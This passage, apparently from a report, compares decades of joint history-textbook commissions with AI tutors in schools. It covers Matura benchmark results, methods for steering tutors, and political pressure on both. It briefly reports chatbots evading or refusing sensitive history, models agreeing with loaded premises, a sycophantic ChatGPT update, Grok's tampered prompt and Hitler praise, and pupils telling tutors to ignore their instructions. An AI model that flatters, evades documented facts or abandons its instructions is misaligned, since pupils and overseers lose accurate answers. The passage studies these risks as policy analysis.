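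In April 2026 Global Voices still described the programme as "expected to reach" its 5,000 schools. On 30 August Musk posted about Grok providing schooling in El Salvador, and Basenor's account of the post repeats the original targets. Neither Global Voices nor Basenor gives the number of schools actually using it, so it is unclear how widely the programme was used in late 2026.

Estonia's AI Leap, by contrast, is run by a non-profit foundation that the state set up with private donors. The foundation negotiated with more than one company, and OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Edu, its version for schools and universities. The programme began in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh years, and put teacher training first. Having a foundation between the ministry and the company makes it easier for Estonia to change supplier, and teachers decide what to use the tool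 for in their own lessons. But this arrangement does not by itself create an agreed core. More than a quarter of Estonia's residents have Russian as their first language, and their children can ask ChatGPT about 1940 in Estonian or Russian. The answer in both languages should state that the Soviet Union occupied and annexed Estonia, though Russia's government still describes the annexation as lawful.

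Peru has avoided the problem for now by starting with mathematics. According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026), a maths tutor combined with a career coach has reached 85 public schools and about 4,500 final-year pupils in Lima since March 2026. A small programme in one subject is easier to check than a general chatbot for a whole country, but it gives Peru no practice with the questions a history tutor would face.

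### How models do on Polish history

A ministry can test whether a tutor fits its schools by giving it the national exam. In *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues did this with the 2023 to 2025 history papers from the Matura, Poland's school-leaving exam. They gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all 112 short questions in Polish, three times each, and had them write on every essay topic. An experienced Matura examiner checked the marks against the official marking scheme.

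All eight models did far better than the pupils, who averaged 44.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, and even the weakest model scored at or above the 94th percentile. The researchers had expected the models to do worse on Polish history than on world history, and six of the eight did, by 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points. Grok 4, for example, scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history. The gap was negligible for the two best models, which suggests that it shrinks as models improve. But the exam papers and their answers are public, so some models may have seen them in training.

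Grok 4's gap is a reason for El Salvador to run a similar test on its own history, because far more has been written about Poland than about El Salvador, which has six million people and a language used mostly in other countries. The models also had trouble with the skill the Balkan workbooks were meant to teach. When asked which of two chronicle excerpts described later events, six of the eight models compared only the excerpts' content and ignored the context in which the chronicler wrote.

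Some essay topics made a claim that a good candidate should reject or at least qualify, such as that wars with Turkey did the most to cause Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 simply agreed with the claim in six of nine such essays. Across all the models, essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, and those that took the right side averaged 14.69. Under a marking scheme like this, a tutor can agree with whatever the question assumes and still get nearly full marks.

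A high score also measures agreement with the Polish examiners who wrote the questions and model answers. A tutor could get every Matura question about the Home Army right and never mention the Lithuanian civilians at Dubingiai if no question covered them. A Polish-Lithuanian panel would have to add its own questions and also put them to the tutor that Lithuanian pupils use.

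## Putting agreed material into textbooks and AI tutors

Pupils can still be taught the old account after two delegations have agreed on every word of a new one. One of the German-Polish recommendations of 1976 asked for German schoolbooks to cover the Polish workers who helped build up heavy industry in the Ruhr. Whether pupils read about those workers depended on people and institutions that had not signed the recommendations: a ministry had to leave room for the subject, an author had to write the paragraph, a publisher had to print it, an approval body had to accept the book, and a teacher had to choose that page.

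Textbook authors also needed copies of the recommendations. According to *Francusko-niemiecki i polsko-niemiecki dialogi podręcznikowe jako elementy procesów pojednania* (Kąkolewski, 2026), West Germany published more than 160,000 copies, and about 300,000 in all by the early 1990s. Poland began with 200 and later printed a few thousand. Its education ministry had declared the recommendations binding on textbook authors, but many of them had probably not seen the text.

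### What stops a recommendation

Pingel's guidebook for the Georg Eckert Institute calls the process of getting agreed material into classrooms an obstacle course. The first obstacle is the curriculum, a compromise between officials and interest groups that teachers carry out in their own way. If the curriculum allows three lessons for the whole of industrialisation, material on the Polish miners has to share that time with the steam engine and the railways. Some ministries also publish the books themselves, or give a private firm guidelines to follow. A commission then has to persuade only one office, but if it fails, no pupil in the country will see the change.

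In other countries, publishers compete but need official approval for each book. Pingel reports the criticism that central approval guarantees uniformity but not quality, and keeps out new methods. Germany has sixteen approval procedures because each state runs its own schools. In April 2006, the publisher of *Histoire/Geschichte* sent copies to the state ministries. Meyer zu Uptrup recalls in *Deutsch-polnische Versöhnungspolitik* answering for the Brandenburg ministry with several pages of comments. DW, the German international broadcaster, called the book the only textbook approved in all sixteen states in its report *Joint German-French History Book a History-Maker Itself*.

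Approval does not oblige anyone to print a better book. Pingel warns that a few large firms can dominate a nominally free market, and that some schools have to reuse the same copies for many classes. A publisher who sells to such schools has little reason to pay for a new edition because of a paragraph about miners. Authors may be willing to write it but know too little about Poland. Commissions' conference reports are sometimes long and give little advice on how to teach a subject.

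The Georg Eckert Institute checked how recommendations on Jewish history had been carried out in German schoolbooks. It traced the gaps to a lack of sources and thorough studies, and to teachers who did not know the approach. The project's members then organised seminars for teachers. But seminars cannot change the exam, and teachers who are short of time choose the pages it covers. If the exam has no question about who mined coal in the Ruhr, a teacher can skip the miners without lowering students' marks.

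### How many schools used the joint books

People who write a joint textbook avoid two of these obstacles because they produce the text themselves and work with publishers from the start, but they still have to win over teachers. Café pédagogique, a French education news site, reports that the first two volumes of *Histoire/Geschichte* sold only 40,000 copies in each country, when 100,000 would have counted as a success. Nathan, the French publisher, printed just 7,000 copies of the third volume.

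Kaufmann (2011), in *Malheureux manuel franco-allemand*, reported that in France the book caught on only in "European sections", classes that do part of their work in a foreign language. Lange-Toennies (2012), in *Französische Lehrbuch-Tradition*, similarly found it mainly in bilingual courses and those leading to the AbiBac, a double French and German school-leaving certificate. The German publisher was nevertheless satisfied with the sales. Demilly (2015), a member of the French parliament, wrote in *Question écrite n° 87453* that French schools hardly seemed to use the book any more, and asked the education minister what she would do about it. The question lapsed when the parliament's term ended in 2017, and the official record contains no reply.

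Café pédagogique gives several reasons why French teachers did not choose the Franco-German history textbook. One teachers' union saw it as a Trojan horse for economic liberalism. A history teachers' journal reviewed it favourably but feared that the state might one day make it almost compulsory. The exercises followed German habits, such as role play and debate, which French teachers of final-year classes were not used to. One exercise asked pupils to write the text of a plaque for the Nuremberg courthouse, and another asked them to propose a reform of the UN Security Council. Then the government dropped compulsory history from the final year of the science stream, which removed many potential readers.

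German teachers had the opposite difficulty. Lange-Toennies found that the third volume followed the French textbook tradition on Napoleon, with a great deal about his reforms and little about his wars, and that its language was hard for the pupils. The shared text was thus unfamiliar in both countries. Few of these complaints concerned the facts, which the commissions had spent decades negotiating.

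The German-Polish series has sold more slowly. DW's *German-Polish history textbook finally approved in Poland* (2024) reports sales of about 30,000 copies by the end of 2023, apparently of the German edition. If the four volumes sold equally well, that is enough of each for 300 classes of 25 pupils. DW reports that every German state approved the series except Bavaria, which objected that it had too little regional history. In Poland, few teachers used even the three approved volumes, because the fourth, finished in 2020, was not approved until July 2024. A teacher who started the series in the fifth year could not count on finishing it in the eighth.

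In *The success of 'Europa*, the commission's two chairs, Julkowska and Bömelburg, call sales a "very limited indicator" of success and say that other publishers are now expanding their coverage of Polish history. They have an interest in saying so and give no figures, but this expanded coverage could easily have a larger effect than the series itself. If a publisher with a tenth of the German market added two good pages on Poland, far more pupils would read them than have ever opened the joint book.

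### Why authors and chatbots avoid hard subjects

This kind of imitation fits Faure's argument that agreed texts give authors the confidence to write about dangerous subjects. The German scholar Claudia Schneider describes how Japanese authors, who had no such text, grew vaguer about Nanjing. The textbook quarrels that began in the early 1980s at first encouraged debate in Japan, and authors retreated to cautious wording only later. Faure does not claim that textbook diplomacy simply worked in one case and failed in the other.

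Chatbots leave similar gaps. Providers have reputations to protect, so they train their models to be less likely to give answers that could cause trouble. A pupil may then get a refusal, an empty reply like the ones about the Vietnam War, or a smooth paragraph that gives no figures and names no perpetrators. Chinese providers also have a legal motive, since rules from 2023 require them to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, has declined to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

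A textbook author with an agreed text can show it to a parent who complains, and the provider of an AI tutor can tell critics that Chinese and Japanese historians chose the wording. If the tutor's context contains a paragraph stating that Japanese troops murdered prisoners and civilians in Nanjing, with the range of estimates of the death toll and who made them, the tutor is also more likely to include those facts in its answer. A panel can check whether this is enough to prevent evasion by asking the same questions with and without the paragraph in the context.

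### Five ways to steer a tutor

If a panel wants every answer about Silesia in 1945 to mention both the German invasion of 1939 and the Polish camps, it has five ways to work towards this.

| Method | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Adds the panel's instructions to every conversation | School, ministry or supplier |
| Retrieval | Adds passages that match the pupil's question | Whoever manages the collection |
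| Further training | Changes the model itself, using sample answers | Supplier, if the provider allows it |
| Provider's own rules | Guide how the provider trains the model for all users | Provider |
| Purchase contract | Obliges the supplier to give notice, access and corrections | Buyer and supplier |

A sentence in the system prompt takes a minute to write, and anyone with access can read it. It makes the right answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. With forty disputes and ten required facts for each, the prompt would contain 400 requirements, nearly all irrelevant to any one question, and the model may miss the two that matter. This could happen when a pupil asks about a great-grandmother's farm near Breslau without mentioning Silesia or 1945. Pupils can also ask the tutor to ignore its instructions, and sometimes this works. The provider's rules also take priority over the school's,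 as OpenAI states in its Model Spec.

Retrieval avoids the long list by giving the model only the passages that fit the question. It fails when the collection lacks the answer or when the search misses it, as could happen with *Vertreibung*. The model can also miscopy the passages it is given.

The supplier can train the model further on sample questions with answers that the panel has approved. This works well for teaching habits, such as questioning a loaded premise or asking the pupil what a document proves, but less well for single facts, because nobody can open the model and check that a particular fact is in it. Correcting one sentence may require another round of training, which can also change answers on subjects the panel never discussed. When the provider releases a new model, the supplier has to repeat the training.

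Of the five, only the provider's own rules reach a pupil who uses an ordinary chatbot at home. No company will write a rule about Silesia for hundreds of millions of users, but a panel could ask for a general rule, such as one against omitting well-established crimes against civilians from a summary of a war. The company may refuse, or it may accept and later rewrite the rule for reasons unrelated to schools.

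A contract can make the other methods last, though it doesn't change any answers directly. It could require the supplier to keep one version of the model for the whole school year, let the panel run its audit before any update, and correct reported errors within a week. Some providers already sell access to dated versions of their models, though they eventually withdraw them. The contract also needs a penalty, such as a payment the ministry withholds, or the supplier may treat it much as Polish authors treated the recommendations their ministry had declared binding.

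### A test with the joint textbook

Werner (2026), in *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*, tried out retrieval on the Polish edition of the German-Polish series. In February 2026 Werner took five questions from the textbook's own exercises, among them whether Alexander of Macedon deserves to be called "the Great" and what effects Stalin's planned economy had. Four systems answered them in Polish:

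- ChatGPT without special instructions
- ChatGPT with a prompt to reason like an analytical researcher
- NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads, here the textbook
- an "agent", a system that plans its own steps and decides when to consult the same textbook

NotebookLM's answers sounded most like a textbook, with plenty of context and connected prose. They were also the hardest to read, averaging 20 words per sentence against 12 for ChatGPT without instructions, although the questions came from books for pupils of about 11 to 15. The agent kept closest to the task and set out its arguments in the clearest order, but its answers sounded formulaic. The researcher prompt produced the best analysis of arguments without using the textbook. Its answer on Brexit, for example, separated claims about values from claims that evidence could test.

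NotebookLM's answer about the planned economy dated Stalin's move away from the New Economic Policy, which had allowed some private trade, to 1792 instead of 1927. The rest of the account was in the right order, from the old policy to the five-year plans and their consequences. Werner calls this a "hinge-fact failure", meaning one wrong fact at the turning point of an otherwise coherent story. The wrong date has the same digits as the right one, but Werner does not trace whether the error began in the uploaded file, the search or the model.

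Most pupils would probably notice that Stalin was not in power in 1792, but they would be much less likely to question the date 1924, and the textbook voice would give them no reason to check. Using an approved source did not guarantee a neutral tone either. On Brexit, NotebookLM wrote of rebuilding the "national soul", while ChatGPT without instructions compared the arguments.

The pilot covers only twenty answers, all read by one researcher, and Werner gives the wrong date as an example of what can happen, not to rank the systems. If that date was the only serious error in the ten answers based on the textbook, the true rate of serious errors could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A ministry therefore has to measure the rate for its own tutor.

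A simple program could catch some of these errors by comparing every date and figure in an answer with those in the passages the tutor retrieved. It would have to use only those passages, because a date that is wrong in the answer may be right elsewhere in the series. Polish history books, for example, have good reason to mention 1792, the year of a war with Russia. The program would miss facts left out of the answer and wrong dates already in the passages.

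### Years for a book, hours for a tutor

The foreign ministers of Germany and Poland gave the go-ahead for a joint textbook in 2008. DHI Warsaw's *Europe. Our story* (2024) points out that sixteen years passed before teachers in Poland could use all of it. This delay was extreme, but textbooks are generally slow to change. Pingel notes that the formerly communist countries began to introduce innovative books only in the second half of the 1990s. New findings often reach pupils first in supplementary material, because publishers cannot reprint a textbook to include them.

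A panel can correct a passage in a tutor's collection within a day, but mistakes spread just as quickly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update. It admitted that it had not announced the change because it expected the effect to be subtle. A more agreeable tutor is also more likely to accept the assumptions in a pupil's question, so such an update would alter its answers about history even if nobody had edited the history passages.

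In May 2025 someone at xAI changed Grok's system prompt without permission. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, until the company reversed the change. xAI later began publishing its system prompts. A panel can see such changes in a published prompt, but it could not have seen OpenAI's change there, because that change was in the model itself.

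A printed book at least lets a teacher prepare a lesson in September and find the same page there in June. A ministry could make an AI tutor nearly as stable by allowing changes to the model only between terms, and after an audit. The panel should be able to correct the collection at any time, as long as it announces each correction the same day with the old and new wording, so that teachers know why two pupils have different answers in their notes.

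### What teachers need

Until 2025, history teachers had little guidance on AI written for their own subject. The American Historical Association's *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education* (2025), which its council approved that July, sets out fourteen principles for schools and universities. A committee of teachers and professors spent nearly two years on them. In 2024, 148 members answered the committee's survey, and 92.6% wanted guidance and sample wording for rules on AI (American Historical Association, 2025). Members who cared about the issue were probably more likely to reply, so the share among all history teachers may be lower.

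The committee kept the principles general because, as the American Historical Association explains, specific advice about AI goes out of date within months or even weeks. The association considers bans impractical and unenforceable, and wants teachers to tell students exactly what they may do. It offers teachers a sample table to help with this. For example, students may ask a chatbot for the key points of an article before reading it, but may never cite a reference they have not looked up.

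In another principle, the committee warns that AI creates "a false sense of certainty" about the past, when a good history class teaches students to work with gaps in the record. This matters most on contested topics. A tutor can give an exact death toll for a massacre when historians have only estimates, and a pupil will write it down. The committee goes too far when it writes that AI has no way to correct itself, since systems like Werner's agent can compare a draft with a source. But teachers cannot assume that the check has worked.

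The committee's most demanding principle is that expertise must come before reliance on AI. Pupils use a tutor because they lack expertise, so a school that applied this principle literally would not use one. A teacher can instead apply it to a single topic. The class could first read the agreed paragraph on Silesia and one or two documents, then question the tutor and mark its answer against the paragraph. The association suggests a similar exercise, in which students compare an AI summary of an article with the original and judge whether it identifies the main points.

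The principles do not cover the material such lessons need, so the panel would have to supply it. Teachers should be able to read the system prompt and the collection, and try the tutor themselves before their pupils do. They also need paid time for training, much as the makers of the joint textbook organised conferences while they waited for approval. Teachers should be able to report a wrong answer, such as one that places Stalin in 1792, to the panel in a minute, and hear within days what caused the error and whether other pupils received it.

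## Keeping the work going under political pressure

A ministry that adds an agreed paragraph to a schoolbook or an AI tutor can later remove it. The Israeli and Palestinian ministries banned the PRIME booklet in the same month they found out about it. West German politicians fought over the German-Polish recommendations for more than a decade, but the commission continued its work. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan halted an American-Soviet textbook project for almost six years.

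### West Germany and the 1976 recommendations

As the commission finished its text in the spring of 1976, West Germany and Poland were negotiating a cultural agreement, and Poland wanted it to include the commission's recommendations. The West German government could not promise new schoolbooks, because the eleven states ran the schools. According to the Foreign Office files Strobel examined, both governments instead undertook to "work towards" schoolbooks that took the recommendations into account. The states consented on condition that the Foreign Office told the Poles that this did not mean carrying out the recommendations or adopting all of them. The ministers signed in June 1976, and Polish officials later accused West Germany of breaking the agreement.

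The states split along party lines. The five led by Social Democrats (West Berlin, Bremen, Hamburg, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia) welcomed the recommendations. Of the six led by the Christian Democrats or their Bavarian sister party, Rhineland-Palatinate, Lower Saxony, the Saarland and Schleswig-Holstein were doubtful or critical, while Baden-Württemberg and Bavaria rejected them. All eleven held that no state had to follow the recommendations.

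Bavaria's education ministry gave its reasons to the state parliament in July 1976. It said the recommendations had no legal force, and that it had already checked its schoolbooks and saw no need to change them. It thought the German historians had simply tried to concede as much as possible to the Poles. It complained that the text left out the Soviet Union's role since 1939, played down the expulsion of the Germans, gave the expellees too little credit for their later achievements, and in effect treated the lost eastern territories as Polish. Baden-Württemberg's minister, Wilhelm Hahn, also found the text one-sided and would support it only after a thorough revision by committees of the states' education ministers.

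Bavaria's complaint about the Soviet Union was justified, since the commission had left out both the Hitler-Stalin pact and Katyn. The complaint about the territories was political. West Germany had accepted the Oder-Neisse border in 1970, but many conservatives held that only a peace treaty with a reunited Germany could make it final. They did not want schoolbooks to treat it as final before then, and better historical writing could not have met that objection.

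Expellees' organisations joined the criticism. *Die deutsch-polnischen Schulbuchempfehlungen zur Nachkriegsgeschichte* (Neuhoff and Parplies, 1976) is a 31-page critique written for the Federation of Expellees. Herbert Hupka, who led the Silesian association, had moved from the Social Democrats to the Christian Democrats in parliament in February 1972, the month the commission first met, according to the author's note in the political journal APuZ (1977). Herbert Czaja, the federation's president, repeatedly questioned the government about the commission into the late 1980s. In 1988 he asked whether Polish delegates had demanded that nobody use German names for formerly German cities. The Foreign Office checked with the Georg Eckert Institute and replied that they had not. Czaja had earlier turned down an offer to talk to the institute's directors.

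Poland pressed from the other direction. In March 1977 its ambassador complained that 46 of about 48 West German schoolbooks took no notice of the recommendations. Publishers had had less than a year to react, so this proves little about them. Poland then refused to expand youth exchanges until the books improved, and made trouble for sports camps that brought together students from Hanover and Łódź. None of this changed any West German state's position. Instead, in 1981 the states' education ministers allowed school maps to show Germany's 1937 borders and to print German place names first, with the Polish ones in brackets.

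Even so, West German schoolbooks covered Poland better in the 1970s and 1980s, after decades of neglect and negative images, according to *The Politics of Historical Memory in Germany* (2010). Even where a state declined to make the recommendations binding, anyone could still use them. The Georg Eckert Institute, which was hardly a neutral judge, found that German books had improved more than Polish ones, whose publishers had often deleted disputed passages instead of rewriting them. The Foreign Office quoted this assessment in about 1987.

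### The commission under martial law

In Poland the challenge came from society. After the authorities legalised the independent trade union Solidarity in 1980, teachers sent in thousands of demands about history lessons. Solidarity wanted the syllabus to treat interwar Poland more fairly, give a critical account of the Soviet Union, and cover the Katyn massacre. Marian Wojciechowski, the deputy Polish chair of the textbook commission, helped negotiate the new syllabus for the education ministry in the spring of 1981. According to Strobel, he got Solidarity to soften its wording. The phrase "Stalin's dictatorship" disappeared, and the mention of Katyn moved from the section on the Soviet occupation to a later passage on diplomatic relations.

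General Jaruzelski imposed martial law on 13 December 1981. Anna Radziwiłł, a Solidarity negotiator who by then chaired the ministry's history syllabus committee, protested against the detention of four of its members. The minister replaced her with Wojciechowski. Yet many of the changes Solidarity had negotiated entered the syllabus from the 1986–87 school year. The 1981 compromise was in writing, and officials could return to it once the political climate allowed.

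The textbook commission missed one conference. Its German members called off the meeting planned for May 1982, partly out of solidarity with interned colleagues outside the commission, and the Polish members complained that nobody had consulted them. A smaller group met in June. The full conference took place in November, but it covered how the two countries wrote national history instead of Germany and Poland since the war. Both governments wanted the talks to continue. The Polish government let the commission's Polish chair, Władysław Markiewicz, travel to West Germany in March 1982, when it was stopping almost all trips to the West.

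The Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl replaced a Social Democrat as West German chancellor in October 1982. Gotthold Rhode, one of the commission's conservative members, argued that the talks must not look like a Social Democratic project, and Kohl wrote in 1985 that he valued them. The commission survived, but it had to put off the post-war topic, and Markiewicz lost his post in 1984 for political reasons.

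### The American-Soviet project

The United States and the Soviet Union began their textbook study in 1977, under a cultural exchange agreement. Howard Mehlinger, a professor of education and Russian history at Indiana University, led the American side. *The forgotten process* (Cull, 2021) describes a plan in which each team would choose widely used history and geography books, translate the other country's, and criticise what those books taught about the team's own country. The teams would not discuss how a country portrayed itself. The Soviet education ministry picked its team. The American sponsors were associations of social studies teachers, publishers, state school officials and scholars of Slavic studies. Mehlinger expected this combination to get the findings noticed.

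The teams exchanged their criticisms in Moscow in December 1979. The Soviet scholars said that American books neglected the Soviet Union's part in the Second World War and that many called Lenin Nikolai instead of Vladimir. Mehlinger later said that the Russians took this error for a deliberate insult. The Americans objected that Soviet books linked a story about smallpox-infected blankets given to Native Americans with the claim that the United States had used germ warfare in Korea. They also said that the books described American race relations as if the civil rights movement had never happened.

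Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that same month, and the meeting planned for 1980 in the United States did not take place. The US/USSR Textbook Study Project (1981) still published both sides' criticisms in an interim report for textbook authors and publishers, who could use it whether or not the scholars were meeting.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev restored the exchanges in November 1985, and the teams finally met in Racine, Wisconsin, two years later. *Americans, Soviets Critique Texts* (Rothman, 1987) reports that many factual errors had disappeared since the interim report, though publishers may have corrected some of them for other reasons. The general picture had changed much less. Soviet books still described American cities as full of poverty and crime and the American political system as controlled by banks. Soviet scholars were offended by American books that described a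 "land of permanent winter" whose government controlled where people lived and worked. The "permanent winter" was a cliché, but the Soviet state did restrict where people could live, through residence permits. So a panel that deletes everything the other side finds insulting will also delete some true statements.

American conservatives attacked the project. *U.S.-Soviet Textbook Cooperation*, on the website of the campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, mocks a more "balanced" discussion of Lenin as a request for a friendlier one, and objects to giving the Soviet Union more credit for its part in the Second World War. The scholars had the better case on the war, because Germany suffered most of its military losses on the eastern front. The scholars could not order anyone to change a book. An editor at Scott, Foresman, a large school publisher, said only that American firms would look for errors, and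 asked scholars to help close gaps of up to 25 years between research and textbooks.

Mehlinger expected politics to matter more than the study. He told reporters that whether a book became friendlier depended mainly on relations between the two countries. The project ended in 1989. Mehlinger wrote its history in *School Textbooks* (1993), mainly from unpublished letters and notes in his own files, and readers who wanted to check a point had to write to him.

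### Laws and state-written books

Parliaments sometimes prescribe an interpretation of history. In February 2005, France passed a law with a clause on the "positive" side of colonialism. Some of the historians who petitioned against it also wanted to repeal other laws about the past, including the 1990 act that punishes denial of Nazi crimes against humanity. The government withdrew the colonial clause a year after it passed, once the Constitutional Council had ruled that it was not a matter for legislation. Unlike that clause, which told teachers how to evaluate an empire, the 1990 act protects facts that courts and historians had established.

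Poland went further in 2018, when its parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to falsely accuse the Polish nation of responsibility for Nazi crimes. It dropped the penalties within months, after protests from Israel and the United States. Under such a law, a historian on a joint panel could hardly have written freely about Poles who betrayed Jews.

Russia's government has taken direct control of the history textbook. Vladimir Medinsky, an aide to President Putin, and Anatoly Torkunov, the rector of the foreign ministry's university, led the writing of a book for final-year pupils that schools began using in September 2023. The book justifies the invasion of Ukraine as a response to Western hostility. It took a few months to write, and the state has since extended the series to younger classes. When Chechen officials objected to a passage that linked Stalin's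 wartime deportations to collaboration with the Germans, the authors rewrote it. Russian citizens with powerful friends could therefore get a correction, but Ukrainians, whose country the book describes as a tool of the West, could not.

South Korea's government tried something similar in 2015, when President Park Geun-hye decided to replace the competing secondary school history books with a single state-written one. Almost no school agreed to try it, and Park's successor, Moon Jae-in, abolished it in his first week in office in May 2017.

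### Should the state decide?

States have a claim to control what schools teach because they require children to attend, taxpayers fund the schools, and voters can remove a government whose curriculum they dislike. If elected officials do not decide, somebody else will, perhaps a publisher or a local committee. In the American South, local control helped keep schoolbooks that described slavery as kindly in use well into the twentieth century. If a ministry does not decide what an AI tutor teaches, a company's staff in another country may.

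The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought this power too dangerous, and called general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". A government is also a party to many of the disputes in a history book, because its own record may be at issue. Pupils cannot leave the room, and a mistake in a single compulsory book reaches all of them.

*Democratic Education* (1987), by the political philosopher Amy Gutmann, accepts that citizens may shape the curriculum through democratic decisions, but not use it to suppress rational discussion of rival views. By that standard, Bavaria was entitled to refuse the recommendations, because teachers and authors could still read and use them. Russia's textbook fails that standard because the state has also made it a crime to contradict the official account of the war. A ministry may therefore choose the topics, hours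 and exams for an AI tutor, but it should not decide which documented killings the tutor may mention.

### The same pressures on AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The first requirement covers historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty, which any textbook commission would support. The second forbids developers to deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must write both requirements into contracts and ask suppliers for documentation, and a supplier may have to pay for removing a model that breaks the terms.

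The order does not cover purchases by states and school districts, although it would cover the schools that the Defense Department runs for military families. It could still influence other schools, because companies often sell the same model to everyone. Brookings notes that the order lists "systemic racism" among the ideological concepts it opposes. If a pupil asks why Black American families owned so little housing after 1945, a good answer has to explain that federal agencies steered mortgage insurance away from Black neighbourhoods. The order does not forbid that explanation, but a supplier afraid of losing a contract has a reason to keep the answer vague.

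In late 2025, Brookings found no sign that most leading chatbots had moved to the right. Grok was the exception, and its owner, Elon Musk, had intervened in public. In July 2025, when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it. The next day's version named low birth rates. Grok still counted as an "establishment liberal" on one of Brookings's two quizzes. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's platform Truth Social, cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets but still came out left of centre. Changing a model's general outlook is harder than changing one answer, which an owner can do overnight. These tests took place before the budget office's instructions, so they don't measure what the order has done since.

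Models differ in their politics without any order from a government. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, reports an experiment in which models from several regions described about four thousand political figures and then rated how favourable their own descriptions were. Models described Jimmy Lai, the Hong Kong publisher and critic of Beijing, more favourably in English than in Chinese, and Deng Xiaoping more favourably in Chinese. Western and non-Western models also differed when the question was in English, and American models differed among themselves. One weakness of the method is that a model may bring the same bias to its ratings as to its descriptions. Buyl and colleagues conclude that attempts to enforce neutrality could become a political tool, since nobody has a neutral definition of neutrality.

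South Korea's AI textbooks faced a different problem, a change of government. In December 2024, before any pupil had used one, the opposition passed a bill against them, but the acting president vetoed it. After the June 2025 presidential election, the new majority took away their official status and made them optional supplementary material. The number of schools using them fell by about half the next term. Teachers and parents had complained of a rushed launch, technical faults and too much screen time. Publishers lost much of their investment. None of the books covered history, which would have given opponents another reason to object.

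### Safeguards

West Germany kept the historians' findings separate from political decisions. Poland repeatedly asked for a government commission with the power to supervise schoolbooks, but the Foreign Office refused because the scholars would have lost their independence. This separation let states reject the historians' text without dissolving their commission. It worked less well in Poland, where Wojciechowski represented the scholars in some settings and the ministry in others. Separation is harder with an AI tutor, because a ministry can edit the historians' words in the system prompt and leave their names on the result. The panel should publish its text in a separate file. The ministry could decline to use it, but would have to mark any wording it added as its own.

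Publishing disagreements has few drawbacks and protects a panel from the suspicion that it is hiding something. By 1989 even a Foreign Office official had begun to wonder whether Czaja had a point, since the commission's public statements did not show where the delegations differed. The scholars themselves were nervous about openness. *Die deutsch-polnischen Schulbuchempfehlungen in der öffentlichen Diskussion der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (Jacobmeyer, 1979) collected the public debate in 433 pages for the Georg Eckert Institute, and Walter Mertineit, the commission's German chair, feared this would restart the quarrel. The members settled the matter in 1980, after the book had appeared. A tutor can also draw on a published record of disagreements when it answers pupils.

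Funding matters most when relations are bad. The American-Soviet project depended on an exchange agreement between governments and stopped when the exchanges did. To reduce this risk, two countries could pay several years' costs for the panel and its audits into a fund in advance. The fund would protect the panel better than it would protect the tutor, because a supplier can switch off a tutor the day the subscription ends, whereas schools can keep using a printed book after a ministry stops paying for it.

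A host institution keeps the files and the contacts when governments fall out. The Georg Eckert Institute was never neutral between Germany and Poland, because it was a German body with German money, but it managed to stay outside party politics. Rhineland-Palatinate joined its governing board in 1977 and was the only state there governed by Christian Democrats until the end of 1979. The state's education minister, Hanna-Renate Laurien, recruited others by asking the Foreign Office not to treat the institute as existing only for the Polish recommendations. State bodies are more exposed to politics. Notes from Poland's *Heads of Polish and Ukrainian national remembrance institutes hold first meeting* (2026) reports that the heads of the two state institutes that deal with wartime history met in Lviv in October 2026 for the first time in eight years. The Polish institute had only an acting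 head because parliament could not agree on a president.

For an AI tutor, the host could keep the test questions, the agreed passages and all earlier answers. If the panel chose a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the host could also keep a working copy, so the tutor would still exist if a government withdrew it from its schools.

Libraries keep old textbooks, so anyone can compare the 1953 and 1962 editions of the Klett book. Outsiders can't compare versions of a tutor's instructions this way unless somebody publishes each change with its date, author and reason. xAI publishes Grok's prompts, so in July 2025 outsiders could read a new line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate, and could see the company delete the line after Grok posted praise of Hitler. The record did not prevent the posts,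 but it gave people a likely cause within days. Since a published prompt does not show changes in the model's training, the panel should also repeat its audit every month and publish the answers beside the list of changes, so that readers can notice a new account of a massacre even when the instructions are the same.

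## Measuring the effect on students

A monthly audit lets a panel see what an AI tutor writes about a massacre, but not whether pupils remember the answer, believe it or think differently about the neighbouring country. Textbook commissions rarely studied these effects either. Faure knew of only one study of changed wording, Multhoff's, and found very little research on how the commissions affected the societies involved. He thinks sponsors judge the work too narrowly by changed passages, because commissions also influence public debate. That may be true, but a commission's influence on debate is even harder to prove than its influence on a textbook's wording.

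Changes in textbook wording, at least, are becoming easier to trace. Adukia and Harrison (2026), in *Separation of Church and State Curricula*, used computational and AI tools to measure how American schoolbooks from 1980 to 2022 portrayed people, topics and values. Public school books from Texas and California were much alike, despite talk of a polarised country, while religious private school books put more weight on religion and character. A panel could compare forty years of Polish and Lithuanian schoolbooks in the same way, but the comparison would not show how the books affected pupils.

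### Four outcomes that get confused

A commission can change a textbook without changing the teaching, because teachers may skip the revised page. Pupils can sit through the lesson and forget it, or remember every fact and keep the same attitudes. People who call a revision successful often mean only that the text changed, while people who fear or praise history lessons are usually thinking of changes in attitudes.

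Unusually, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) checked all four in *Curriculum and Ideology*. They studied a new politics curriculum that China introduced in its senior high schools between 2004 and 2010 with the stated aim of shaping students' beliefs.

| Outcome | What the team compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
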